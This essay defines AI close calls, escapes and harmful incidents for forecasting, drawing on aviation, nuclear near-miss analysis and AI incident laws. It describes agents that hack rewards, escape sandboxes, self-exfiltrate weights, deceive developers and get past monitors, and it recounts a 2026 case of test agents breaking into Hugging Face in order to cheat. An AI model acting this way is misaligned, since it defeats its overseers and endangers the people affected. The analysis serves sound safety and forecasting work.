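# What counts as a close call with a misaligned AI: defining escapes and harmful incidents for forecasting

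## What a close call is and why it is hard to define

A close call with a misaligned AI is an event in which an AI system takes an unauthorised action that could have led to severe harm, but something prevents that harm. This might be a technical control, human intervention, the AI's own limits or luck. Forecasters' estimates of how likely such events are by a given date depend heavily on what counts as a close call, and people who write about AI risk define the term very differently.

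Most of the systems concerned are AI agents. Unlike a chatbot, which answers one message at a time, an agent receives a goal, such as repairing a program or booking a trip, and takes many steps towards it with tools such as a web browser, without a person approving each step. An AI is misaligned when it pursues something its developer or user did not want. An agent that misreads a date and books the wrong flight has simply failed, whereas one that reports a booking it never made because the report earns a good score is misaligned. Researchers call the second behaviour reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

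Developers train and test agents in sandboxes, isolated computer environments where mistakes should not affect real systems. An agent escapes when it acts outside the environment that its operator (the organisation or person running it) meant it to stay in. It can escape by sending commands to someone else's machines while its weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) stay on the developer's. If an AI copies its weights to a machine that the developer does not control, this is called self-exfiltration.

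### Five terms that people confuse

The invented examples below all concern one agent, which handles drug orders at a hospital.

| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An event or condition that could plausibly lead to harm but has not | The agent's password also opens the patients' dosing records, and nobody has noticed |
| Close call | An unauthorised action that could have led to severe harm, but something stopped it | To save on stock, the agent changes forty patients' doses; a pharmacist spots it before anyone takes one |
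| Harmful incident | An AI system's action does cause harm | The pharmacist is away that day, and two patients fall ill |
| Warning shot | An event that shows a danger clearly enough to change what people believe or do | The story leads the news for a week, and the health minister bans agents from dosing records |
| Lasting loss of control | People cannot reliably stop or correct the AI, and this goes on | Copies of the agent keep altering records for months from machines that nobody can find |

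The rows overlap. Every close call is also a hazard in the broad sense, since harm could have come of it and did not. What sets it apart is that the agent acted, so that only a remaining barrier or good fortune stood between the action and the patients. The same act can be a close call on Tuesday and a harmful incident on Wednesday, depending on who is at work. It can even be both at once, if it does a little damage and narrowly misses doing a great deal. (Laws and official reporting schemes have their own versions of some of these terms, which do not all agree.)

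Loss of control is the hardest term to define because writers differ on how long it has to last. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes a model straying so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent or contain the results, but sets no minimum duration. *'Warning shots' for AI*, a page from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that a company "lost control of its AIs" in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked another company for several days. It also warns that loss of control could end in permanent human disempowerment. A forecasting question that asked only about "loss of control" would already have resolved Yes if a temporary loss counted. If only permanent disempowerment counted, there might be nobody able to resolve the question.

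### How a forecasting question resolves

A forecasting question states an event and a deadline, and forecasters give the probability that the event will happen in time. Written rules, called resolution criteria, decide the answer. Good criteria also name a source, such as an official statistic or a company's published report, and make clear who will read the evidence and announce the result. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares resolution criteria to a legal contract because they fix what people are predicting and how the site will score their predictions. Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question there, and they follow the criteria. The background text above the criteria informs forecasters but does not normally affect the answer.

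A yes-or-no question on Metaculus can resolve as Yes, No or Ambiguous, or it can be annulled. Administrators resolve it as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened because reports conflict or the expected source has gone silent. They annul it when the facts are clear but the criteria give no clear answer, or when an assumption behind the question turns out to be false. Forecasters receive no score for ambiguous or annulled questions. According to Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the site rejects questions that need more than about fifteen minutes of an administrator's time, unless they are important enough to justify the work. For questions of unusual importance, it sometimes appoints a Resolution Council, a person or group whose judgement settles the matter. A question about a close call would probably need one of these exceptions.

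Forecasters can disagree about whether an event happened even when the subject is ordinary. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear who had won, because the parties had not defined "regularly sell" or "restaurant", and an arbiter had to decide. Forecasts about AI agents have a deeper problem than imprecise wording, because careful people disagree about which event they want to predict.

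Suppose a developer tests an agent in a sandbox, where its task is to shorten delivery times at a simulated chemical plant. The agent gets out of the sandbox, reaches a real plant and sends a command to open a valve, apparently mistaking the plant for part of the exercise. The valve does not move because a fitter locked it for repairs that morning. If it had opened, people nearby could have died. Now suppose two questions share the headline "Will there be a close call with a misaligned AI before 2028?"

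- Will an AI agent act outside its sandbox, before 1 January 2028, in a way that could have killed someone?
- Will people catch an AI agent, before 1 January 2028, trying to cause serious harm that nobody asked it to cause?

The answer to the first question is Yes, but the answer to the second is No because the agent was trying to shorten delivery times. Both questions are carefully worded. A forecaster who expects many accidents and little malice could reasonably put 90% on one and 5% on the other, and a newspaper that printed either figure under the shared headline would mislead its readers. Metaculus's approval list includes a check that the headline is neither broader nor narrower than the criteria.

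*Systematizing epistemics*, a forum discussion of how to resolve forecasts, includes the principle that the intent of the question's author should guide the resolution when the wording is ambiguous. Metaculus instead sticks to the text where it can, on the grounds that two people who both read the criteria carefully should not get different scores for understanding them differently. A contributor to *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* complains that official answers on Metaculus sometimes depart from common sense on a technicality, which is a reason to consider intent. But intent helps with the valve case only if the question's author had already decided whether well-meaning accidents count.

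### What a definition has to settle

People can disagree about how capable an AI must be for its action to count as a close call. Suppose a weak model in the same test had written a plan to open the valve but had no way to reach it. Some people would see an early sign of danger, and others would see only text. A question writer can set a capability threshold, the minimum ability that an AI must have, or must have shown, for its action to count. Without one, a clumsy attempt with no chance of success counts the same as an attempt that failed only because the valve was locked. If the threshold is too high, the question leaves out the early cases that forecasters most want to hear about.

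Intention is harder to define. Metaculus recommends the Clairvoyance Test, which it credits to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who sees the future perfectly could say for certain whether its criteria came true. One of Metaculus's examples of a question that does poorly on the test is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" Even a clairvoyant would need to know what an AI's goal is and how to tell one goal from another. Metaculus advises writers to replace such a question with several narrower ones that somebody can check. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, partly follows this approach. It scores each case on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and on deception, meaning the steps it took to avoid detection or hide what it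 did. Investigators can look for concealment in an agent's logs, but judging whether it knowingly exceeded its scope still involves some of the difficulty of defining intention.

The severity of a harmful incident can be measured by counting the injured or adding up the losses. A close call causes few or no losses, so somebody has to judge what would have happened if one thing had gone differently. That judgment depends on which thing is changed. If the fitter had not locked the valve, an alarm might still have alerted the plant's staff. If the alarm is imagined away too, the outcome is worse. Anyone willing to imagine enough barriers removed can turn almost any software fault into a near-disaster. *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" among the ways a question can miss the uncertainty its author cared about, and a loosely defined "could have" creates many such pathways.

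A definition also has to settle whether human fault matters. Most people would want to exclude a case where a user told the agent to attack the plant, because that is a crime committed with a tool. It is harder to decide about a case where an engineer left the sandbox connected to the internet by mistake. Excluding every event that involves human error would leave very few, because people build every sandbox and an escape nearly always means that somebody built one badly. But if human error makes no difference, the question may end up measuring how carefully companies set up their tests, which is worth knowing but is weaker evidence of what AI agents are inclined to do.

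Question writers often settle all of this but forget to ask what evidence would prove the event happened. The operator usually holds the logs, and it may not have noticed the event or may not want to publish them. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that in the 2026 cases it covers, people took at least several days, and sometimes weeks or months, to detect the unwanted behaviour. An event in December can easily go undetected until after a year-end deadline. Metaculus warns that a question is more likely to resolve No when the burden of proof is high or when the evidence takes a lot of research to find.

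Leaving mistaken reports aside, the chance that a question resolves Yes is the chance that the event happens multiplied by the chance that, if it does, proof becomes public in time. A forecaster who puts those at 60% and 50% should answer 30%. A reader who takes the 30% as the forecaster's estimate of the risk of a close call will understate that estimate by half.

Late discovery can also spoil a question when the event happened before the question opened. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would introduce a certain feature before 2026. Facebook had already done so before the question opened, but the question's author didn't know, and administrators resolved it as Ambiguous. An undiscovered AI escape could spoil any question about the "first" escape in the same way.

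### Early proposals from the forums

People on AI safety forums were arguing about where to draw these lines, mostly for warning shots, years before there were many real cases to sort. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, defined a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk from AI. "Substantial" meant that more than half of those who had been sceptical or dismissive changed their minds. The example was an AI as clever as a very clever politician that escapes and tries to take over the world, but takes over only North Korea.

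Kokotajlo doubted that anything like this would happen, arguing that any AI able to do frightening damage would be close to able to succeed outright, and that an AI in that narrow range would probably recognize its position and wait. One person who replied to the post disputed both how narrow that range is and the 50% standard, under which COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning shot about pandemics. This person expected plenty of smaller scares, with AI systems embezzling money or threatening their users. Another reader noticed that a really well-written book could meet the definition. That seems a serious flaw for forecasting what AI systems will do, since a book can change minds without any AI having done anything.

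A proposal closer to a forecasting question appeared in the comments under *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, an autumn 2023 dialogue between the forum writers habryka and ryan_greenblatt. In it, habryka had predicted "tons of evidence" within a few years that AI systems were not aligned with their makers, and somebody asked for a version specific enough to bet on. One commenter suggested asking whether, before any AI escape or takeover, people will catch an AI in real use "clearly seriously trying to do an egregiously bad action" that nobody had prompted or directly trained it to do. Trying to escape or to make a bioweapon would count. The commenter added that this was not a confident prediction. Another expected the answer to be No, as long as the question excluded agents given a goal like maximising profit, which might come up with harmful steps along the way.

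This is a better start than a poll of sceptics. It concerns what the AI does, gives examples, and addresses one kind of fault by excluding behaviour that people asked for. But "clearly", "seriously" and "egregiously" leave most of the decision to whoever resolves the question. The words "in production" would by themselves exclude the July 2026 intrusion, which began in a test.

*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction from AI?* (Charbel-Raphaël and cozyfractal, 2024) defines a convincing warning shot by the reaction to it, as one after which more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. In a comment, Peter Barnett proposed a specific event instead, in which an AI is caught copying out its own weights in a way that only an attempt to escape could explain. Another commenter thought this would impress technical people but not national security officials, who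 might see it as an odd fault that the company had caught and fixed. The commenter thought an AI that designed new weapons would get the officials' attention at once.

That exchange points to an objection to the whole exercise, which is that a warning shot is a social fact. Whether an event becomes one depends on who hears of it, what they already believed and what else is in the news that week. After the July 2026 intrusion, one forum commenter made this argument and observed that in France a ban on social media for under-15s had crowded the story out. Another held that an event counts only if it is scary compared with earlier warning shots. By that standard, two identical escapes could get different labels because one came first. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) treats people's reaction as what matters most. Its tests include whether an event is visceral, sudden and unexpected,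 and whether it turns people against further AI development. People must also blame AI for the event, but the authors say it is "not critical that AI was actually responsible".

Their examples from before capable AI agents show how poorly the reaction to an incident can match its severity. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. They did no physical damage and never reached the pipeline's controls, yet the shutdown that followed led to petrol queues and White House involvement. Attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 were more sophisticated and did real damage, but few people outside the security field remember them.

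The objection seems right about warning shots. Strict criteria can still measure reactions, since a pollster could ask policymakers whether they want AI development to stop and report the share who say yes. But that would measure politics, and a forecaster would learn little from it about how AI agents behave. A close call is a better thing to forecast because whether the agent sent the command and what kept the valve shut don't depend on anyone being alarmed. Attention still affects what evidence is available. Investigators, journalists and legislators press hardest for the logs of events that have already frightened people, so a close call that frightened nobody may leave no public record for a resolver to read.

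## How aviation, nuclear power and other fields measure a near miss

Investigators in aviation and nuclear power have spent decades judging how close disaster was in cases like the locked valve, where nothing broke. They separate how an event ended from how easily it could have ended worse. Air accident investigators judge the risk of a worse ending by the defences that were left. Nuclear analysts calculate a probability, which gives a clearer definition but needs data that nobody yet has for AI agents.

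### Aviation's three classes

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sorts events into accidents, serious incidents and incidents. *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004), a page of British government guidance, defines an accident as an event in which somebody dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft goes missing or takes damage that would normally need major repair. A broken arm counts as a serious injury, but a simple fracture of a finger, toe or nose does not. In the wording that the Civil Aviation Authority of Sri Lanka publishes, an incident is any other occurrence that affects or could affect safe operation.

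In aviation, a serious incident is one whose circumstances indicate "a high probability of an accident". *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, published in Malta by the Bureau of Air Accident Investigation, defines it as one in which an accident "nearly occurred", and notes that accidents and serious incidents differ only in the result. Two aircraft that miss each other by a few metres have therefore had the same kind of event as two that collide.

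Annex 13 does not give a number for "high probability". The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Classifying Serious Incidents Based on Attachment C of Annex 13* (2022) explains a test added to the annex's guidance in July 2020. Investigators ask what the most credible outcome would have been if the event had gone further. If that outcome is not an accident, they class the event as an incident. Otherwise, they look at the defences still in place, such as a trained crew, air traffic control, cockpit alerts or a spare hydraulic system, ignoring any that had already failed. They class the protection as "effective" and the event as an incident if an accident would have required several defences to fail by coincidence. They class the protection as "limited" and the event as a serious incident if few or no defences remained or only luck prevented an accident.

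In the Bureau's examples, an engine failure in a single-engine aircraft is a serious incident over a city or mountains but only an incident over an airfield. The failure of one engine on a twin-engine jet in cruise is also only an incident, because the credible outcome is a diversion to another airport. If two aircraft on a collision course pass within 100 feet of each other and controllers notice only at that moment, that is a serious incident. It would probably have been only an incident if both crews had received and followed automatic collision warnings.

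This test limits how many barriers investigators can assume would have failed. They count the defences that remained and consider the most credible outcome because, as the Bureau points out, every incident would otherwise look catastrophic. In the valve case, the sandbox had already failed, so it doesn't count. If the plant always locks that valve when software can reach it, the lock is a strong defence. If a fitter merely happened to lock it that morning, the plant avoided harm mostly by luck, and the incident's class depends on whether an alarm or an alert member of staff would have stopped the harm.

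The test still leaves a lot to judgement. Each country decides for itself which events are serious, and the Bureau reports a suspicion that countries investigate too few of them. Annex 13 also lists 20 examples, which some countries were treating as a checklist. Hong Kong's investigators, the AAIA, warn that an event on the list may not be serious if effective defences remained. The Aviation Safety Network does use a list to decide which near misses to include in its public database. A list is quicker to apply and gives more consistent answers, but it can miss events its writers did not foresee, which seems a serious drawback for AI.

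### A scale for harm and lost protection

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates actual harm and lost protection on the same scale. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990 to communicate how much events matter for safety, according to the IAEA's *INES User's Manual* (2009). Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Events with no safety significance are called "deviations".

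Raters look at radiation doses and releases, at effects inside the site, and at "defence in depth", the layers of protection meant to prevent an accident. IAEA slides say this last criterion is used to determine how close an event came to causing actual consequences. If the criteria give different levels, the event gets the highest one. But ratings for lost protection alone stop at level 3, so an event that had about an even chance of becoming a meltdown would still be rated an "incident" if it caused no release and no contamination inside the plant.

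Public attention affects which events enter the international record. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not require its plants to use the scale, but it sends the IAEA a rating when an event reaches level 2 or attracts international public interest. A minor event that frightened people can therefore be recorded when an equally minor one is not.

### Scoring an event by what could have followed

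The NRC has its own, more exact method. In 1978 a review committee urged it to analyse "precursors", events that could have been the early steps of a serious accident. After the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in 1979, the NRC set up a programme to do this. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two calculations, both based on a computer model of the particular plant.

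If something disrupted the reactor, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that disruption. If equipment was broken for a time but nothing disrupted the reactor, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. They count equipment that failed as failed, but give equipment that worked its ordinary chance of failing, because a pump that started that day might not have.

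The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page lists the current cut-offs. An event normally counts as a precursor at a probability of one in a million, an "important" precursor at one in 10,000 and a "significant" one at one in 1,000. The NRC includes significant precursors in its reports to Congress.

| Event | Probability of core damage | Class |
|---|---|---|
| South Texas 1, July 2024: loss of outside power | 1 in 250,000 | Precursor |
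| Waterford, March 2024: transformer fire and automatic shutdown | About 1 in 170,000 | Not a precursor |
| Catawba 2, February 1996: loss of outside power with a backup generator unavailable | 1 in 500 | Significant precursor |
| Davis-Besse, found in 2002: damaged reactor vessel head and possible faults in emergency cooling | About 1 in 170 | Significant precursor |
| Davis-Besse, June 1985: loss of main and emergency water supplies to the steam generators | 1 in 100 | Significant precursor |

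The Waterford fire scored higher than the South Texas power loss but did not count as a near miss, because the NRC raises the cut-off at some plants for events that disrupt a reactor. The higher cut-off, about one in 56,000 at Waterford, is meant to screen out ordinary shutdowns. Anyone who knew only the usual cut-off of one in a million would have resolved a forecasting question about Waterford wrongly.

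How common near misses seem depends largely on the choice of cut-off. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants issued 165 event reports in 2024, from which analysts selected 24 for study and identified ten precursors. From 2015 to 2024 they identified 74 precursors, of which two were important and none significant. A forecaster could therefore reasonably put the chance of a "near miss" at an American reactor next year at almost 100% if any precursor counts, about 20% if it must be at least important, and much less if it must be significant. The two important precursors also made up about 65% of the total risk from all 74, so a bare count is a poor guide to danger.

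Precursor analysts also assess how close an event came to an accident separately from who was to blame. In 2023 a backup generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, and the NRC concluded that there had been no "performance deficiency" by the operator. The analysts still scored the failure and classed it as a precursor for both of the plant's reactors. An AI forecasting question could do the same, because how close an escape came to killing someone does not depend on whether an engineer left a connection open by mistake. The question could still exclude such cases for another reason.

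### Closeness as a conditional probability

The same idea works for any severe harm:

**closeness = P(severe harm | event)**

The closeness of a near miss is the probability that severe harm follows, given that the event has happened. It doesn't measure how often such events happen or how bad the harm would be. Multiplying closeness by the yearly number of similar events gives the expected number of disasters per year.

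Applying the formula requires specifying the harm. Sandman (2014), a risk communication consultant, recalls that the public saw Three Mile Island as a serious accident, while the nuclear industry called it a false alarm because very little radiation escaped and nobody died. The NRC leaves it off the precursor list because the core was damaged. That makes it an accident if the harm is defined as core damage, though it was at most a near miss if the harm is defined as deaths.

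Suppose an agent has left its sandbox and is sending dangerous commands to a chemical plant. A monitor that should block the commands fails with probability 0.2. The only other safeguard is the engineer on duty, who failed to step in 5% of the time in drills. If the two failures are independent, closeness is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01.

But in the drills the monitor was working and its alarm sounded. When the monitor fails there is no alarm, and suppose the engineer then misses the commands half the time. Closeness is now 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, ten times as high, although neither the monitor nor the drill results have changed. The engineer's overall failure rate is 14% rather than 5%, because it averages over the times when the alarm sounds and the times when it doesn't. (If 5% really were the overall rate, closeness could not exceed 0.05, since both barriers cannot fail more often than one of them does.)

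Nuclear analysts have to look for overlaps of this kind, and they search up to a year of a plant's other reports to find them. In one of the NRC's examples, a backup generator fails its monthly test and turns out to have been useless since the previous test. During that month the plant had taken its other backup generator out of service for five days of maintenance, so for those five days neither would have worked.

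Barriers against a capable AI agent can also fail together because the same agent faces all of them, even if the barriers have nothing in common. An agent that has got past a monitor may use the same skill on the next barrier, whereas a broken pump does not try to disable other pumps. Suppose one agent in ten is highly capable and gets past any given barrier 80% of the time, while the others do so 10% of the time. Each barrier then fails 17% of the time on average. If failures were independent, two barriers would both fail in about 3% of cases, but the true figure is about 7% because most double failures involve the highly capable agents. For an agent known to be highly capable, the figure is 64%.

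Agents can also retry after a failed attempt. If a barrier fails against 5% of attempts and an agent makes 20 independent attempts, it has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. An estimate of how close the agent came to succeeding therefore has to cover everything it could have done before someone stopped it, including attempts it never made.

### How people misread near misses

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when luck decided the result. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but quite differently after a failure.

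In later experiments, participants made a risky choice themselves. Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. People in that group were more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. This suggests that reporting the correct probability may not be enough to stop readers from feeling too safe.

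How people respond to a near miss depends on its details. In an experiment about a hurricane threat, *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) found that people who heard about a harmless earlier near miss took fewer precautions than people who heard nothing. Hearing about a near miss with obvious damage did not have this effect. *How near misses influence disaster decision-making* (Dillon-Merrill) distinguishes a "resilient" reading, in which the system coped, from a "vulnerable" one, in which disaster almost happened. The valve story supports both readings, since a plant manager could say that the safety lock worked and a worker beside the valve could say that only a fitter's timing had saved them.

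Expertise doesn't seem to prevent the mistake. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports studies in which risk professionals, like the general public, became less protective after near misses involving floods or hurricanes. *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near‐misses* found a similar effect in two experiments with 51 and 104 participants, who felt luckier after a wheel of fortune stopped close to a large penalty.

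The research is more mixed than Sandman suggests in calling it "unequivocal". *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a study of farm safety in Ireland, cites some work in which farmers became more cautious after a near miss and some in which they became less cautious. Sandman also gives a good reason why reassurance can be rational. Someone who doesn't know how often near misses end in an explosion learns a little about the ratio every time nothing explodes, while someone who already knows that it is one in 20 should take each near miss as a warning.

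One close call that ends harmlessly is very weak evidence of safety, and it may be strong evidence that such events happen more often than anybody thought. Suppose you think a certain kind of event ends in disaster either one time in ten or one time in 1,000, and you consider the two rates equally likely. After one harmless event, the probability you give the higher rate should fall only from 50% to 47%. After 20 harmless events in a row, it should fall to 11%. Those 20 events are reassuring only if the danger has stayed the same, which is hard to assume about AI agents because developers keep replacing them with more capable ones.

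After a disaster, people overestimate how often near misses lead to one, because nobody goes back to list the near misses that led nowhere. Tinsley wrote in 2023 that many, if not most, man-made disasters come after near misses. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow that most near misses lead to disasters. Safety trainers often quote a fixed ratio of near misses to accidents. The Railway Association of Canada's *Shared Lessons about Near Miss Reporting Across Industries* (2023) repeats an old model with 300 near misses and 29 lesser incidents for every serious one. Other counts have found 600 harmless events for each serious accident, or 189 for each injury that kept someone off work for more than three days. These studies counted different things, and a forecaster couldn't use any of the ratios to predict how many AI close calls to expect before a catastrophe.

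### Nuclear-weapons close calls

In January 1961 an American bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Drollette, an editor at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, recounts that one bomb parachuted into a tree and the other ended up under almost 20 feet of mud. In 1963 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told Pentagon officials that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion. This leaves open how likely the wires were to cross. If the last safety device would have worked in 999 of 1,000 such crashes, it did its job, but if it would have worked in only half of them, the country was extremely lucky. Engineers could at least try to estimate that probability by testing the device.

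No such test exists for cases that depended on human decisions. Historians still argue about Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. Some believe that Soviet leaders feared it was cover for a real attack and that a misstep could have led to war. Others find little evidence that anyone in Moscow came close to ordering a strike. More documents might show what the leaders believed, but even a complete archive would not show what they would have done after another false alarm. Historians cannot repeat the events to estimate how likely a strike would have been in that case, and the same problem will often arise with AI close calls.

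There isn't a reliable list of the cases either. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Can't Trust Gov. Figures About Nuke Close Calls* (2023) describes errors and missing events in the Pentagon's list of nuclear weapons accidents, and suggests that hundreds more may qualify because the definition is loose. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that secrecy about such incidents hinders accountability and learning.

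### What carries over to AI agents

The central method carries over well to AI. A resolver can name the severe harm, take the failed barriers as given, and estimate how likely the remaining ones were to hold. Blame can be a separate criterion. This kind of analysis can take months. The NRC gives a plant's operator 30 days to comment on a precursor analysis, and when its report on 2024 came out in April 2025, two of the ten results were still preliminary. A question that closes in December and needs an answer in January would not leave enough time.

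Other industries also show why close calls go unreported. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that reporting systems rarely aim both to learn from incidents and to punish people for them, because fear of fines discourages people from coming forward. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes an analysis of two decades of uncrewed NASA flights, which found that near misses were less likely to be reported when the agency put less emphasis on safety. A rise in reported close calls at an AI company could therefore mean that its agents have become more dangerous or that its staff have become more willing to report.

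Failure rates can't be estimated for AI in the way they are in these fields. Engineers can test a type of pump many times and collect its failures from working plants, and the results are useful because the next pump of that type will behave in much the same way. A developer can test a monitor against its current agents, but the result may not hold for the next model, or for the same model in a situation the test did not include. The usual definitions don't fit perfectly either. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* describes near-miss errors as unintentional deviations, whereas an AI agent may cross a boundary on purpose and then adapt to whatever is meant to stop it.

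For now, the answer to a forecasting question that required "closeness of at least 0.1" would depend mostly on who made the estimate, because two careful experts could rate the same escape 0.02 and 0.3. Aviation's coarser choice between effective and limited protection is probably a better model, but investigators should count barriers as one if the same ability or the same mistake would defeat them all. For example, an agent that can fool one monitor can probably fool another built on the same AI model.

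## How laws and reporting schemes define AI incidents

Aviation has a separate class for events that nearly ended in an accident, but most laws on AI incidents do not. They usually apply only after a death, an injury or serious damage. Forecasters who copied the wording of these laws into their questions would get carefully drafted definitions, but would usually exclude close calls such as the chemical plant whose valve stayed shut.

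The main official definitions come from the OECD, the European Union, California and New York. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published definitions that governments can choose to adopt. The EU's definitions are in its AI Act and in a Code of Practice that developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the Act. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both state laws cover "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

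| Definition | Harm required | Does potential harm count? | Do deception or loss of control count without injury? | Are tests excluded? | Who reports to whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Harm to health, property, communities or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of certain rights | No | Only if another listed harm follows | No | No duty to report |
| OECD serious incident | Death, or a serious form of those harms | No | Only if another listed harm follows | No | No duty to report |
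| OECD hazard | None | Yes, if an incident could plausibly follow | Yes, on the same condition | No | No duty to report |
| EU AI Act serious incident | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | No | Only if another listed harm follows | The duty concerns systems on the EU market | Providers of high-risk systems to national authorities |
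| EU Code of Practice | The AI Act's harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach | No, but a breach can count before further harm follows | Yes, if it amounts to such a breach | No general exclusion | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, except in cases of deception | Only in cases of deception | Deception can; loss of control cannot | Only for deception, in tests designed to elicit it | Frontier developers to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
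| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California | Frontier developers to an office in the Department of Financial Services |

### The OECD's incidents and hazards

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* distinguishes incidents from hazards. An incident is an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" a harm the paper lists. A hazard "could plausibly lead to" one of those harms. *Name it to tame it*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes more than 18 months of deliberation over the wording.

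The OECD's definition of an AI hazard covers circumstances as well as actions, so the hospital agent's access to the dosing records would count even if it never changed a dose. If a hundred companies connect agents to their payment systems, each connection may count as a hazard. A forecasting question about whether an AI hazard will occur this year would therefore resolve Yes almost immediately.

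The word "plausibly" is also much weaker than aviation's "high probability", and the definition doesn't distinguish remote dangers from imminent ones. A question writer could still use the list of harms but also require that the agent acted without authorisation and that few barriers remained.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) turned the definitions into a standard report form. The form has 29 criteria, chosen from 88 candidates in four existing frameworks, and seven of them are mandatory for anyone who uses it. The form complements national rules and does not require companies to fill it in.

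### Europe's two reporting channels

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. General-purpose models have a separate reporting channel under Article 55, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. An agent that escapes from its developer's internal test is more likely to fall under Article 55, because nobody has put it on the market as a high-risk product.

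The Act's definition covers indirect causes. Standard Intelligence, a compliance company, gives the example of an AI system whose wrong medical analysis leads a doctor to harm a patient. The event counts even though the doctor made the final decision. This is sensible for a regulator who wants safer medical software, but a forecast about misaligned AI that used this definition would count simple errors, since neither the EU's definition nor the OECD's depends on what the system was trying to do.

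Standard Intelligence lists reporting deadlines of two days for widespread infringements of rights or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the EU AI Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on how to clarify them and gave August 2026 as the start date for the reporting duty. Two months later, in its "digital omnibus" proposal, the Commission asked to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems, so anyone writing a forecasting question based on Article 73 should state which duties they assume are in force.

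The Code of Practice comes closer to covering escapes. It asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and counts cyberattacks and a model's self-exfiltration as breaches. An agent that copied out its own weights could therefore trigger a report without injuring anyone. It is less clear how the Code applies to unreleased models.

### California's four kinds of incident

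AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Californian law, which recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, leads to death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

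A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also (1) give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, (2) evade the control of its developer or user, or (3) act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

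Deception is the only kind of incident that can count before anyone is harmed. Legislators seem to have narrowed the law on purpose, since a California Assembly analysis lists limiting some kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm" among the changes to the bill. The agent that sent a command to the locked valve would not have caused a critical safety incident, but it might have if it had also erased the command from its logs to hide it from its developer.

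The July 2026 intrusion was a test of this wording. While OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, the models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for information that would help them cheat, according to Fortune (2026). At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the local news site Mission Local.

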